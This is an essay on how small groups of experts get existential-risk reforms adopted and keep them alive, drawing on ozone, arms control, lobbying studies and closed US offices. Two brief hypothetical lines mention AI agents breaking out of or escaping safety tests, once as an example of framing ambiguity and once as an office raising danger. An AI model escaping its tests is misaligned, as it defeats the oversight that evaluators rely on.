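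Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that politicians' attention can jump to a new problem overnight and leave just as fast, but a major proposal takes years or decades to become workable and acceptable. Anyone who starts drafting after a disaster will probably finish too late. Much of the earlier work is what Kingdon called softening up, in which specialists circulate an idea, others criticise and change it, and potential opponents get used to it. A group that wants a law on DNA orders should therefore write the bill before the next pandemic and show it to the people most likely to object. It can also prepare for several triggers, since nobody knows whether a laboratory accident, an attack or a natural outbreak will come first.

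Cairney also warns against answering indifference with more evidence. Research can reduce uncertainty (a lack of knowledge), but it does much less to reduce ambiguity, which exists when people can understand the same problem in several ways. For example, when an AI agent breaks out of a test, one politician may see a computer security failure and another a warning about human survival. More data on the incident will not settle which description to use, but that choice largely determines which committee takes up the incident and which remedies seem relevant.

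Kingdon compared people who promote proposals in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney reports that later studies of smaller countries and regional governments found that such people can sometimes do more to create their own opportunities. That is a reason to try a reform in one state before taking it to Congress.

Policy windows can also stay open much longer than Kingdon's model implies. Carter and Jacobs found this in British climate policy from 2006 to 2010, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*. (This is Michael Jacobs, who advised Gordon Brown in government, not Alan Jacobs, who studied pensions.) The model explains reforms better than it predicts them, because any success looks in hindsight like a moment when the three streams met. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also lists explaining stability among the model's problems, which matters because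 most reformers will face long periods without change.

### Why governments listened about ozone

In a separate theory from political science, politicians turn to a network of experts when they do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want. A minister may not know, for example, whether banning a chemical would help or hurt the country. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, calls a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a policy problem an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials often look beyond their usual advisers only after a crisis.

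According to Haas, politicians may ask experts for advice to justify a decision they have already made, to defend waiting, or to have someone to blame later. Experts called in for these reasons still sometimes persuade a government to go further than it intended. Their influence lasts longest when they get posts inside ministries and international bodies.

Haas's best-known case is the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroying ozone. Thirteen years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN's environment programme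 has its headquarters.

The ozone community included officials as well as scientists. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Rowland, Molina and Robert Watson of NASA alongside Richard Benedick, a senior State Department official. They gathered findings, passed them to governments and manufacturers, persuaded individuals and gained control of some decision-making channels. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which changed the situation for every other government and company.

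They did this with imperfect models. Scientists knew of at least 192 chemical reactions in the stratosphere, and Haas notes that most models used no more than about 150 of these and other processes to project ozone levels a century ahead. The projected harm to health depended heavily on how fast emissions grew, and was 90% greater at 2.5% a year than at 1.2%. The experts could say that lower emissions would reduce the damage, but not how much damage would occur.

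The negotiators also benefited from the threat of legislation at home. Senator John Chafee introduced two bills on the subject in 1987, and Benedick told him at a hearing that May that the bills had helped in the talks.

Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, give DuPont's interests a much larger role. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits offered DuPont and a few other producers a market for more profitable chemicals. They also credit the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, similarly describes how chemical firms first opposed a binding treaty, then supported it and competed to sell substitutes.

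These accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ in emphasis. DuPont had little reason to prefer costlier substitutes until scientists made regulation likely, and the scientists might have failed if no substitute had been expected. Reformers should therefore look for a company that would gain from their proposal. For example, firms that already screen DNA orders lose business to competitors that don't, so they have a reason to support a law requiring every firm to screen.

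It is unclear how often experts succeed in this way. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most research on epistemic communities covers groups of scientists and single cases. Researchers are more likely to choose a case in which the experts influenced the outcome.

People who study existential risk also fit Haas's definition unevenly. Asteroid scientists fit it well, because anyone with the same observations can calculate the same orbit. AI safety researchers share a policy aim, but they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and they rarely check one another's work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on making AI behave as intended and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is very small and only one person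 coded it, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to exceed 28%. Legislators who ask whether anyone has confirmed a worrying result may therefore often be told that nobody has tried.

### Arms control without agreement on the goal

A group can win reforms even when its members disagree about fundamentals. In the 1950s and 1960s, American physicists, economists and strategists worked out why two hostile countries might both gain from limiting their weapons. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the path from their ideas to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against missiles.

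The strategists wanted to limit missile defences because defences could make a surprise attack more likely. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and needs 100 to destroy the other. If a surprise attack would leave the victim with 200, the victim could still retaliate, so neither side gains by striking first. A defence that can stop 150 missiles would be nearly useless against all 1,000, but after a surprise attack it would let only 50 of the victim's 200 through. In a crisis, each government might then attack first for fear that the other would.

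Adler found two camps among the strategists. One blamed conflict on clashing national interests, while the other thought that weapons themselves caused tension and wanted fewer of them. Both agreed that arms control was useful in the short term, and hardly anyone in either camp rejected the other's recommendations. Adler also credits the strategists with much of the practical work. They helped prepare negotiating positions, persuaded members of Congress, proposed ways to verify compliance, suggested reviews and conditions for withdrawal, and passed their ideas to the Soviet Union.

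The 2018 essay *The purposes of arms control* argues that successful agreements have served several aims at once, because experts never agreed on one. Supporters of the ABM Treaty included people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. A proposal on existential risk can also attract supporters with different aims.

But a mixed coalition may not keep pursuing the experts' goal. Cameron (2020) attributes the arms treaties of 1963 to 1972 largely to political crises that were undermining both superpowers at home and among their allies. If so, leaders used the strategists' theory because it suited them. Cameron recounts that by 1985 Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped develop the theory, thought arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators had lost sight of stability.

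### How often lobbying works

A random sample of lobbying is a better guide to an ordinary proposal's chances than famous treaties are. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) took such a sample in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They drew organisations from official lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the latest federal issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

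Policy had not changed at all on roughly six in ten issues by the end, and defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. A small group should therefore expect to fail in most years and plan to return with the same proposal. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, though money can still matter, since rich groups may have won earlier fights and now need only to block changes.

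Baumgartner and colleagues counted 2,221 important advocates on the issues they studied, and about 40% of them were government officials. Few officials were neutral. A group with little money may therefore do better to recruit an official who will argue for the proposal than to hire another lobbyist. The sample covers mainly issues before Congress, so it is weaker evidence about decisions that agencies make alone.

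Money helps people get meetings. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), an experiment with 191 congressional offices. A political organisation asked each office to meet some of its local members, who had all donated to campaigns. It told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for donors. Experts who don't donate can still meet the junior staff who draft bills, but they may need an intermediary to reach the legislator.

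A meeting can change policy when the request is easy to carry out. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira et al., 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, randomly chosen mayors were invited to a session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Learning about the research made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The letters were cheap, mayors could order them without anyone's permission, and the benefit arrived within the mayor's own term. Few measures against extinction have all these advantages, so a single briefing on one of them will probably achieve no more than this. The result is more relevant to persuading a minister to publish a risk assessment, which needs no one else's approval, than to getting a bill through two chambers.

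### What officials say about catastrophic risk

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in and around government in late 2019 and 2020. They included civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, and people from companies and non-profits. All worked on AI or biotechnology. The researchers found them through trusted contacts and then through referrals from other interviewees, so the sample is not representative, and nobody checked the interviewees' accounts of their own influence.

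Most doubted that governments were ready. In late 2019 one senior adviser feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had with terrorism after September 2001. They blamed more than politicians' incentives. One compared legislators to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time for anything except the next problem. If lack of time is the obstacle, a short draft that needs little further work will help a legislator more than a long report.

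Several interviewees stressed timing and vocabulary. One said that an adviser can rarely change anything after the parties have taken fixed positions, but can shape a new subject by helping to define its terms. Another said that when a health ministry asks a finance ministry for money for "preparedness", finance officials want to know what the word covers and what return the money will bring, and they have no standard definition. Health officials would do better to ask for a specific number of laboratories and say how many days sooner the laboratories would detect an outbreak.

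One interviewee who worked to influence Congress persuaded a senior aide to take an aspect of catastrophic risk more seriously. The two then changed a small piece of wording in a directive, which led to significant spending on related ethics research. The interviewee said the legislator "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". Expert minorities hope for this kind of influence, but it is also a fair example of what worries their critics, because an aide and an outsider redirected public money while the elected member hardly knew why.

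### Placing experts inside government

Some organisations go further and lend the government an expert. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. In a typical policy fellowship, an outside body pays the fellow's salary for about a year, and the office gets a specialist it could not otherwise afford. The fellow can read a technical bill quickly, learn how the office works and draft amendments. Some fellows stay in government afterwards, which is how Haas expects expert influence to last.

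A fellowship also gives whoever pays for it some influence over what a legislator hears. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funds much of the work on existential risk, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI already causes, and that rules favoured by people in this network could help the largest developers. Horizon replied that its funders did not choose the fellows or where they worked.

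Horizon's answer addresses whether fellows are told what to say, but not how they are selected. A programme that recruits people interested in catastrophic risk will mostly supply advisers who think it important, even without instructing them. A donor who funds many fellowships can gain a presence in legislators' offices without contributing to any campaign. Programmes can disclose who pays for each fellow and raise money from many sources, and offices can keep fellows away from bills that would directly benefit their funders. Congress could avoid most of the problem by paying for its own specialists, as it did until it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

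Dependence on a few donors can also damage the experts' cause. Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* studies lawyers and other advocates who work on existential risk, drawing on 53 interviews and time spent inside one of their organisations. Criticism of the movement grew in late 2022 after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged much of a fortune once worth $29 billion to reducing existential risk, and was later convicted of fraud. Experts who had nothing to do with the fraud still had to explain the movement's connection to him.

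### How adoption fails

Officials may laugh at a proposal on existential risk before they read it. One person Nathan and Hyams interviewed hoped to be able to tell a general about working on existential risk without seeming like a "doomsday prepper". Another preferred to speak of "tail end risk mitigation", because talk of global catastrophe scared senior leaders. Several thought speeches and articles by respected figures such as Henry Kissinger made the subject safer to discuss. Advocates can use duller language to get a meeting, but the law itself should still refer to extinction.

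Legislators more often reply that they have other things to do. In one version that Bliss quotes, they ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". An expert can answer by proposing a measure that also helps with a more immediate problem. Better detection of new pathogens, for instance, would be useful in an ordinary flu season.

Public quarrels among experts do more damage than ridicule, because they give politicians a respectable reason to wait. Haas notes that when experts split into rival camps, governments tend to decide on political grounds instead of technical ones. Hiding the disagreement would be dishonest, and it would fail as soon as a reporter called the other camp. The arms controllers' approach of publishing the range of estimates and asking critics beforehand whether they would support the specific measure anyway works better. Some will,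 particularly if the measure is cheap or would produce evidence that could settle the argument.

An agency may also adopt the proposal and use it for something else. A defence ministry that receives money to study the dangers of AI may spend it on building better weapons, and a commerce department may turn a testing office into a service for exporters. The drafters can guard against this by naming the danger in the text, requiring a separate account of the spending and giving an outside body the right to see the results. The agency's managers will resist some of these terms, so the sponsors should settle them before the managers start to think of the money as their own.

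Finally, a reform can depend too much on one or two people. Rob Portman left the Senate in January 2023, less than two weeks after the catastrophic risk Act became law. Gary Peters, its other sponsor, did not stand again in 2026 and leaves in January 2027, so neither will be there to ask for the missing annex. Committee staff often leave sooner than the members they work for. While the original sponsors are still in office, experts should recruit a younger member of the same committee and give that person a task, such as questioning the agency's head at a hearing, so that someone who remembers what was agreed is still there when the first deadline passes.

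## Keeping the reform alive and testing whether it works

A reform that experts win quietly is easy for a later government to undo, because voters who have never heard of an office will not notice when it loses its staff or money. Some of the features that helped the reform pass, such as a low cost and no new powers for anyone, make it even easier to undo, because few people would lose their jobs and nobody would lose powers if it disappeared.

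The legal scholar Scheffler (2024) describes "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance in the United States. Congress and the courts have since repealed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect and some "with remarkably little fanfare". For example, the Act created a 15-member expert board to hold down the cost of public insurance for older people. No president ever nominated a member, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. An office created by a few pages of a defence bill is in more danger than this board, which was part of one of the best-known laws of its time.

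### How often agencies close

Many political scientists used to think that government agencies almost never closed. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had closed. But he had listed only the agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed in between.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this mistake by starting with every agency created between 1946 and 1997 that appeared in the US government's official manual. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had closed by the end of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, although Lewis's article gives 62%. In most cases another agency took over the work, so many of these closures were drastic reorganisations. They usually went much further than the new name and narrower remit that Britain gave its AI institute in 2025.

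Politics affected the risk of closure more than anything else a reformer could plan for. An agency was about 67% more likely to close in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president in office when it opened. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. It more than tripled if one party had controlled both when the agency opened and the other party later controlled both. American offices should therefore be somewhat safer from abolition after January 2027, when a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress.

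Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive decision. A separate line in the budget made no clear difference to survival. Lewis left out advisory bodies and small offices, which a group of experts is most likely to win and which may well close more often.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies in the same period lasted longer if Congress protected them from the president. Congress can give an agency's leaders fixed terms, require members from both parties, or let the agency send its budget request to Congress without White House approval. These protections were rare, with 14% of the agencies having fixed terms and 5% having a rule on party balance. Lewis explains that a president cannot easily steer a protected agency away from what Congress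 wanted, so Congress has less reason to close it.

Fixed terms probably protect officials less than they did in those years, because in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions before their terms ended. Fixed terms also do little for an office inside the White House, because an adviser whom the president distrusts has no influence even with a secure job.

Good performance may not save an agency. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers were no more likely to close executive agencies that missed their targets than agencies that met them. They were more likely to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up, particularly ones that were often in the news. This is one advantage of keeping an office out of the news.

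### Why some reforms last

The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that programmes are most vulnerable in their first ten years. He cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a young programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially. At 4.5% a year, more than a third would do so within a decade. The research covered US federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003. They found that a programme was more likely to end or shrink as the balance of parties in Congress moved away from what it was when the programme passed.

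In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argues that a reform survives such changes when people reorganise their businesses or careers around it. After Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, airlines bought aircraft, redesigned their routes and built up hub airports for a competitive market, so few of them wanted the old rules back. The tax reform of 1986 lowered tax rates and removed many special exemptions, but hardly anyone had made investments that depended on those exemptions staying repealed. Lobbyists asked for new ones, and Congress granted many of them.

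A law requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders could last, as airline deregulation did, because firms that had bought screening software would resist repeal. People depend much less on a report published every ten years. Its writers can increase that dependence by publishing data that insurers, hospitals or city planners use in their own work, as Britain's AI institute did for model testers with its free testing software. Those users will complain if the data stop, even if they know nothing about extinction risk.

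### The Office of Technology Assessment

When Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the office had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Its studies explained subjects such as nuclear weapons, computers and medical technology to legislators. Its founders put six senators and six representatives, half from each party, in charge so that neither party could control it.

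Critics had three main complaints. They said it duplicated the work of Congress's other research and audit agencies. Its studies often took eighteen months or more, by which time Congress might already have voted. And some Republicans thought it favoured the Democrats. They particularly resented a 1984 paper on missile defence by Ashton Carter, the physicist who later briefed Nunn and Lugar. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence, which President Reagan was then promoting, was too unlikely to be the basis of national policy.

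The Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government, and they wanted to show that they would start by cutting Congress itself. The office was small enough to abolish, which made a better headline than trimming a larger agency. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative from New York, led an effort to save it and won a vote in the House, but the Senate refused to keep it. The office closed on 29 September 1995.

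Supporters said the office had saved $368 million, enough to run it for almost 17 years, by criticising a plan to replace the Social Security system's computers. But nobody who benefited knew about it. The office worked for legislators and their staff, who had many other things to defend that year. The National Endowment for the Arts, which pays grants to artists and museums, had far more enemies in the same Congress. It lost about two fifths of its budget but survived because arts organisations across the country lobbied for it.

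The law that created the technology office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it. Rush Holt, a physicist who represented New Jersey, tried for years to persuade colleagues to do so. The House rejected small sums for the office in 2014, 2016 and 2018, by a narrower margin each time. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. By then the Government Accountability Office had set up its own team to assess science and technology, which gave legislators some of what they had lost but also a reason not to reopen the old office.

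### The White House pandemic office

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa that began in 2014, the Obama administration created a unit for global health security within the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president. The unit had no statutory basis. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, merged it with a team that dealt with weapons of mass destruction. The unit's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the government.

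Covid-19 arrived less than two years later. Beth Cameron, who had run the unit under Obama, argued that closing it had slowed the American response. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged team, replied that the merger had kept the expertise and removed duplication. Neither could prove their case. Trump received warnings about the virus from other officials and did not always act on them, so he might have ignored a separate unit too.

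President Biden restored the unit in January 2021, but the next president could have closed it just as easily. Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr, the senior Democrat and Republican on the health committee, wanted something more permanent. Their PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual spending bill, created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Burr retired from the Senate a few days later. Biden's White House described the office's work as advising the president, coordinating departments before and during outbreaks, and building the government's expertise.

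The reformers had almost everything this kind of work requires: a recent disaster, a sponsor from each party, a must-pass bill and a statute. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general. It had 15 staff at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, though Goodman reported for CNN that it once had about 20. Its staff met regularly with other departments about bird flu until Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025.

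Then Biden's staff left and the new administration did not replace them. Trump chose Gerald Parker, an experienced biosecurity official, to lead the office. Think Global Health says the office had no director after the inauguration, but the health research organisation KFF listed Parker in the post. Parker resigned in mid-2025, and the office stood empty for about a year, although Congress had not repealed the law or voted to close the office.

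In early July 2026, during a very large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the White House appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to run the office. Brenner was on loan from the health department and had no staff. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office as an "army of one". The White House answered that three of its councils were handling preparedness together. Outsiders could not easily check this, and that month the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested government records to find out what was being done.

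On 30 November the administration made Brenner acting head of the FDA, as CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reported. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* covers Brenner's career without mentioning the pandemic office. In early December 2026 it was unclear who, if anyone, was running the office.

### What a statute protects

Both offices lost their staff while the laws that created them stayed in force, one because Congress withheld its money in 1995 and the other because the president left its jobs vacant in 2025. Neither Congress nor the president had to win a vote on whether the country still needed the office. The Israeli commission for future generations ended similarly when parliament did not appoint a new commissioner. The Hungarian government, by contrast, had to write its changes into a new constitution.

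A statute keeps the office's name and duties in law, so a later government can revive it quickly. Trump could put Brenner in charge without asking Congress to create a post. A statute also gives critics a stronger argument, because they can accuse a president of neglecting a legal duty rather than just making a different choice. But it cannot ensure that the office has competent staff or that a president listens to them.

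Lewis probably overstates the protection, because an agency with no employees still counts as surviving if it remains in the official manual. Halving the risk of formal closure is useful, but a reformer cares whether anybody is doing the work.

Drafters can make an empty office harder to hide. The law could require the president to name a director within 90 days of a vacancy, set a minimum number of staff, and require the office to publish its staff numbers every six months. It could also provide money that the White House may spend only on this office. A president might still disobey, and a court might decide that nobody has the right to sue. But the chair of a congressional committee could then ask about a specific failure that began on a known date.

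### Four steps from an office to a lower risk

An office can survive for decades without making anyone safer. To find out whether it makes people safer, an evaluator has to follow its work through four steps, each of which needs different evidence.

| Step | What to ask | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Did the office do its work? | Reports, tests and exercises, compared with what the law requires |
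| Decision changed | Did anyone with power act differently? | Drafts, budgets or orders from before and after the advice, and accounts from the people who decided |
| Risk reduced | Did the decision make a catastrophe less likely or less severe? | A measurable improvement, such as faster detection of a new virus, which outsiders have tested |
| Difference made | Would it have happened anyway? | Plans and forecasts written beforehand, and comparisons with places or companies that had no such office |

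Offices mostly report outputs, because they can control and count them. The White House pandemic office wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks, and its last staff passed it to the National Security Council. One former official told NOTUS that people there had probably taken it out but might not be following it. There is no good evidence that officials are acting on the playbook, and the same is true of RAND's assessment of catastrophic risks.

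A document from before the advice arrived helps show that a decision changed. If a health ministry had planned to stockpile 10 million masks but ordered 50 million after reading the office's report, an evaluator can look for the reason in emails and minutes. Interviews are weaker evidence, because officials may credit the office out of politeness and its staff have an interest in a flattering account.

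The third step is harder because preparations can look good on paper and fail in practice. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, points out that Britain was supposedly among the best-prepared countries before Covid-19 and then did worse than people had hoped. Checklists of plans and laboratories had missed something important. A better test is an unannounced exercise in which officials could send a harmless sample with an unfamiliar genetic sequence to several hospitals and time how long the public laboratories take to notice it. Nunn and Lugar's programme was easier to test because inspectors could count destroyed missiles.

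The last step often reduces the credit an office can claim. Suppose an AI institute finds ten dangerous flaws in a model and the developer fixes all of them before release. If the developer's own testers would have found eight of the flaws in time, the institute was responsible for only two of the fixes. To estimate this, the developer could give an auditor its own list of flaws before seeing the institute's. A government that sends outbreak specialists to regional health departments could choose at random which regions get them first and compare how quickly each region spots an outbreak. A national office can't be tested this way because there is only one. The answer can remain uncertain, as with Wales's cancelled motorway, which the government also lacked the money to build.

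The chances of success at each step multiply. For example, an office might have an 80% chance of doing good work, that work a 30% chance of changing a decision, and the new decision a 50% chance of reducing the risk. If there is also a 40% chance that nobody else would have brought about the change, the chance that all four are true is about 5%. Founders Pledge supports reforms of this kind but admits that the value of broad improvements to political institutions is very hard to establish.

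### How much an office has to achieve

Even a 5% chance may be worth paying for if the benefit is large enough. Suppose an office costs £60 million a year, the planned budget of Britain's AI institute before the increase of October 2026. Britain has about 69 million people. Suppose also that the government values preventing one death at £2 million, roughly the figure British transport officials use for road safety.

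Valuing 69 million lives at £2 million each gives £138 trillion. The office breaks even if its yearly reduction in the chance of extinction is £60 million divided by £138 trillion, which is about 0.00004 percentage points, or 1 in 2.3 million. At £2.5 million per life, the required reduction falls to about 1 in 2.9 million.

The calculation counts only people now living in Britain. If officials gave the same value to all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, the office would break even at about 1 in 270 million. Counting future generations would lower the requirement much further, but people can find the British calculation persuasive without accepting a theory about the distant future.

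Whether 1 in 2.3 million is a large reduction depends on the size of the risk. Strong forecasters in *Forecasting Existential Risks* gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 7,800 a year if spread evenly. The office would need to remove one part in 300 of that risk, or one part in 1,800 if the specialists' estimate of 6% is right. If the office has only a 5% chance of achieving anything, it has to achieve 20 times as much when it succeeds, a reduction of about 1 in 115,000.

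*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined at roughly 1 in a billion a year. Eliminating them all would provide less than a four-hundredth of the risk reduction the office needs. An asteroid programme therefore has to be justified by the far more common impacts that would kill many people but not everyone.

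The £138 trillion figure calls for some caution. It is more than 40 times Britain's yearly national income, so the country could never pay it. Officials base the value of a life on what people would give up for a small reduction in their own risk of death. It is reasonable to use that value for a small reduction in everyone's risk, but people might consider a single disaster that leaves no survivors much worse than 69 million separate deaths.

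Passing this test shows that an office would be worth its cost if it reduced the risk by a certain amount, but not that it actually does so. A useless office with the same budget would get the same result, and so would one that increased the danger, for instance by letting AI agents escape from its own tests. Nobody can measure the reduction directly either, because if the yearly risk fell from 1 in 7,800 by 1 in 2.3 million, the world would look the same in almost every year.

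The 2025 analysis has a similar limit on a larger scale. It simulates halving all human-caused extinction risk over the next century and finds very large benefits, but it assumes the halving and doesn't model any office, treaty or law that would bring it about. It also cites a review of ordinary disaster programmes in which the typical benefit was about four times the cost. Floods and storms recur, so researchers can at least compare damage before and after a programme starts.

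The calculation also compares the office with doing nothing. A treasury official should ask what else £60 million could buy, because spending it on DNA screening or on guarding laboratories might reduce the risk more. The official needs evidence from the four steps to make that comparison.

### Whether a symbolic office does harm

An office that changes no decisions may be worse than a waste of money if people believe it is protecting them. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that many regulatory laws reassured an unorganised public, which then stopped paying attention, while the regulated companies kept most of what they wanted. The 1997 Dutch code for companies fits this description well.

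Experiments on climate policy suggest that offering a weak measure can reduce support for a stronger one. In 2019 the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on support for a carbon tax. Some participants also heard about a painless alternative, signing households up for green electricity unless they opted out. They were less likely to support the tax, even though the alternative would have cut emissions by much less. The effect also appeared among people involved in making policy. A powerless AI office could likewise make legislators less willing to consider binding rules.

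But the effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the alternative would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax. This suggests that false hope causes much of the effect. A small testing institute can hardly reassure most voters, since they will never learn that it exists. Ministers and legislators do know about it, though, and they are the most likely to decide that they have dealt with the subject.

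Weak measures have sometimes come before strong ones. The first US federal law on air pollution, in 1955, paid for research but gave federal officials no power to order factories to cut emissions. Fifteen years later, Congress passed a Clean Air Act with national standards. The Montreal Protocol began with only partial cuts, but in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals.

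These cases do not prove that the weak measures helped. Americans grew much angrier about pollution during the 1960s, and Congress might have acted sooner without a research programme to point to. Researchers also tend to remember the weak laws that led to stronger ones. After the 2022 law on catastrophic risks, by contrast, Congress got its report but has not insisted on the plan that should have followed.

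The experiments suggest that, as an easy precaution, an office can state at the start of every report what it has no power to do, such as see a model without the company's permission or stop its release. Its founding law can also require an outside review after three years, using the four steps as its questions, and a vote in the legislature on the result. If the reviewers cannot find one important decision that the office changed, legislators would have to decide in public whether to give it more power, change its task or close it. Sponsors may dislike this, because a review gives opponents a chance to close the office. Without a review, however, an ineffective office could keep its name and budget for decades while people assume that it works.
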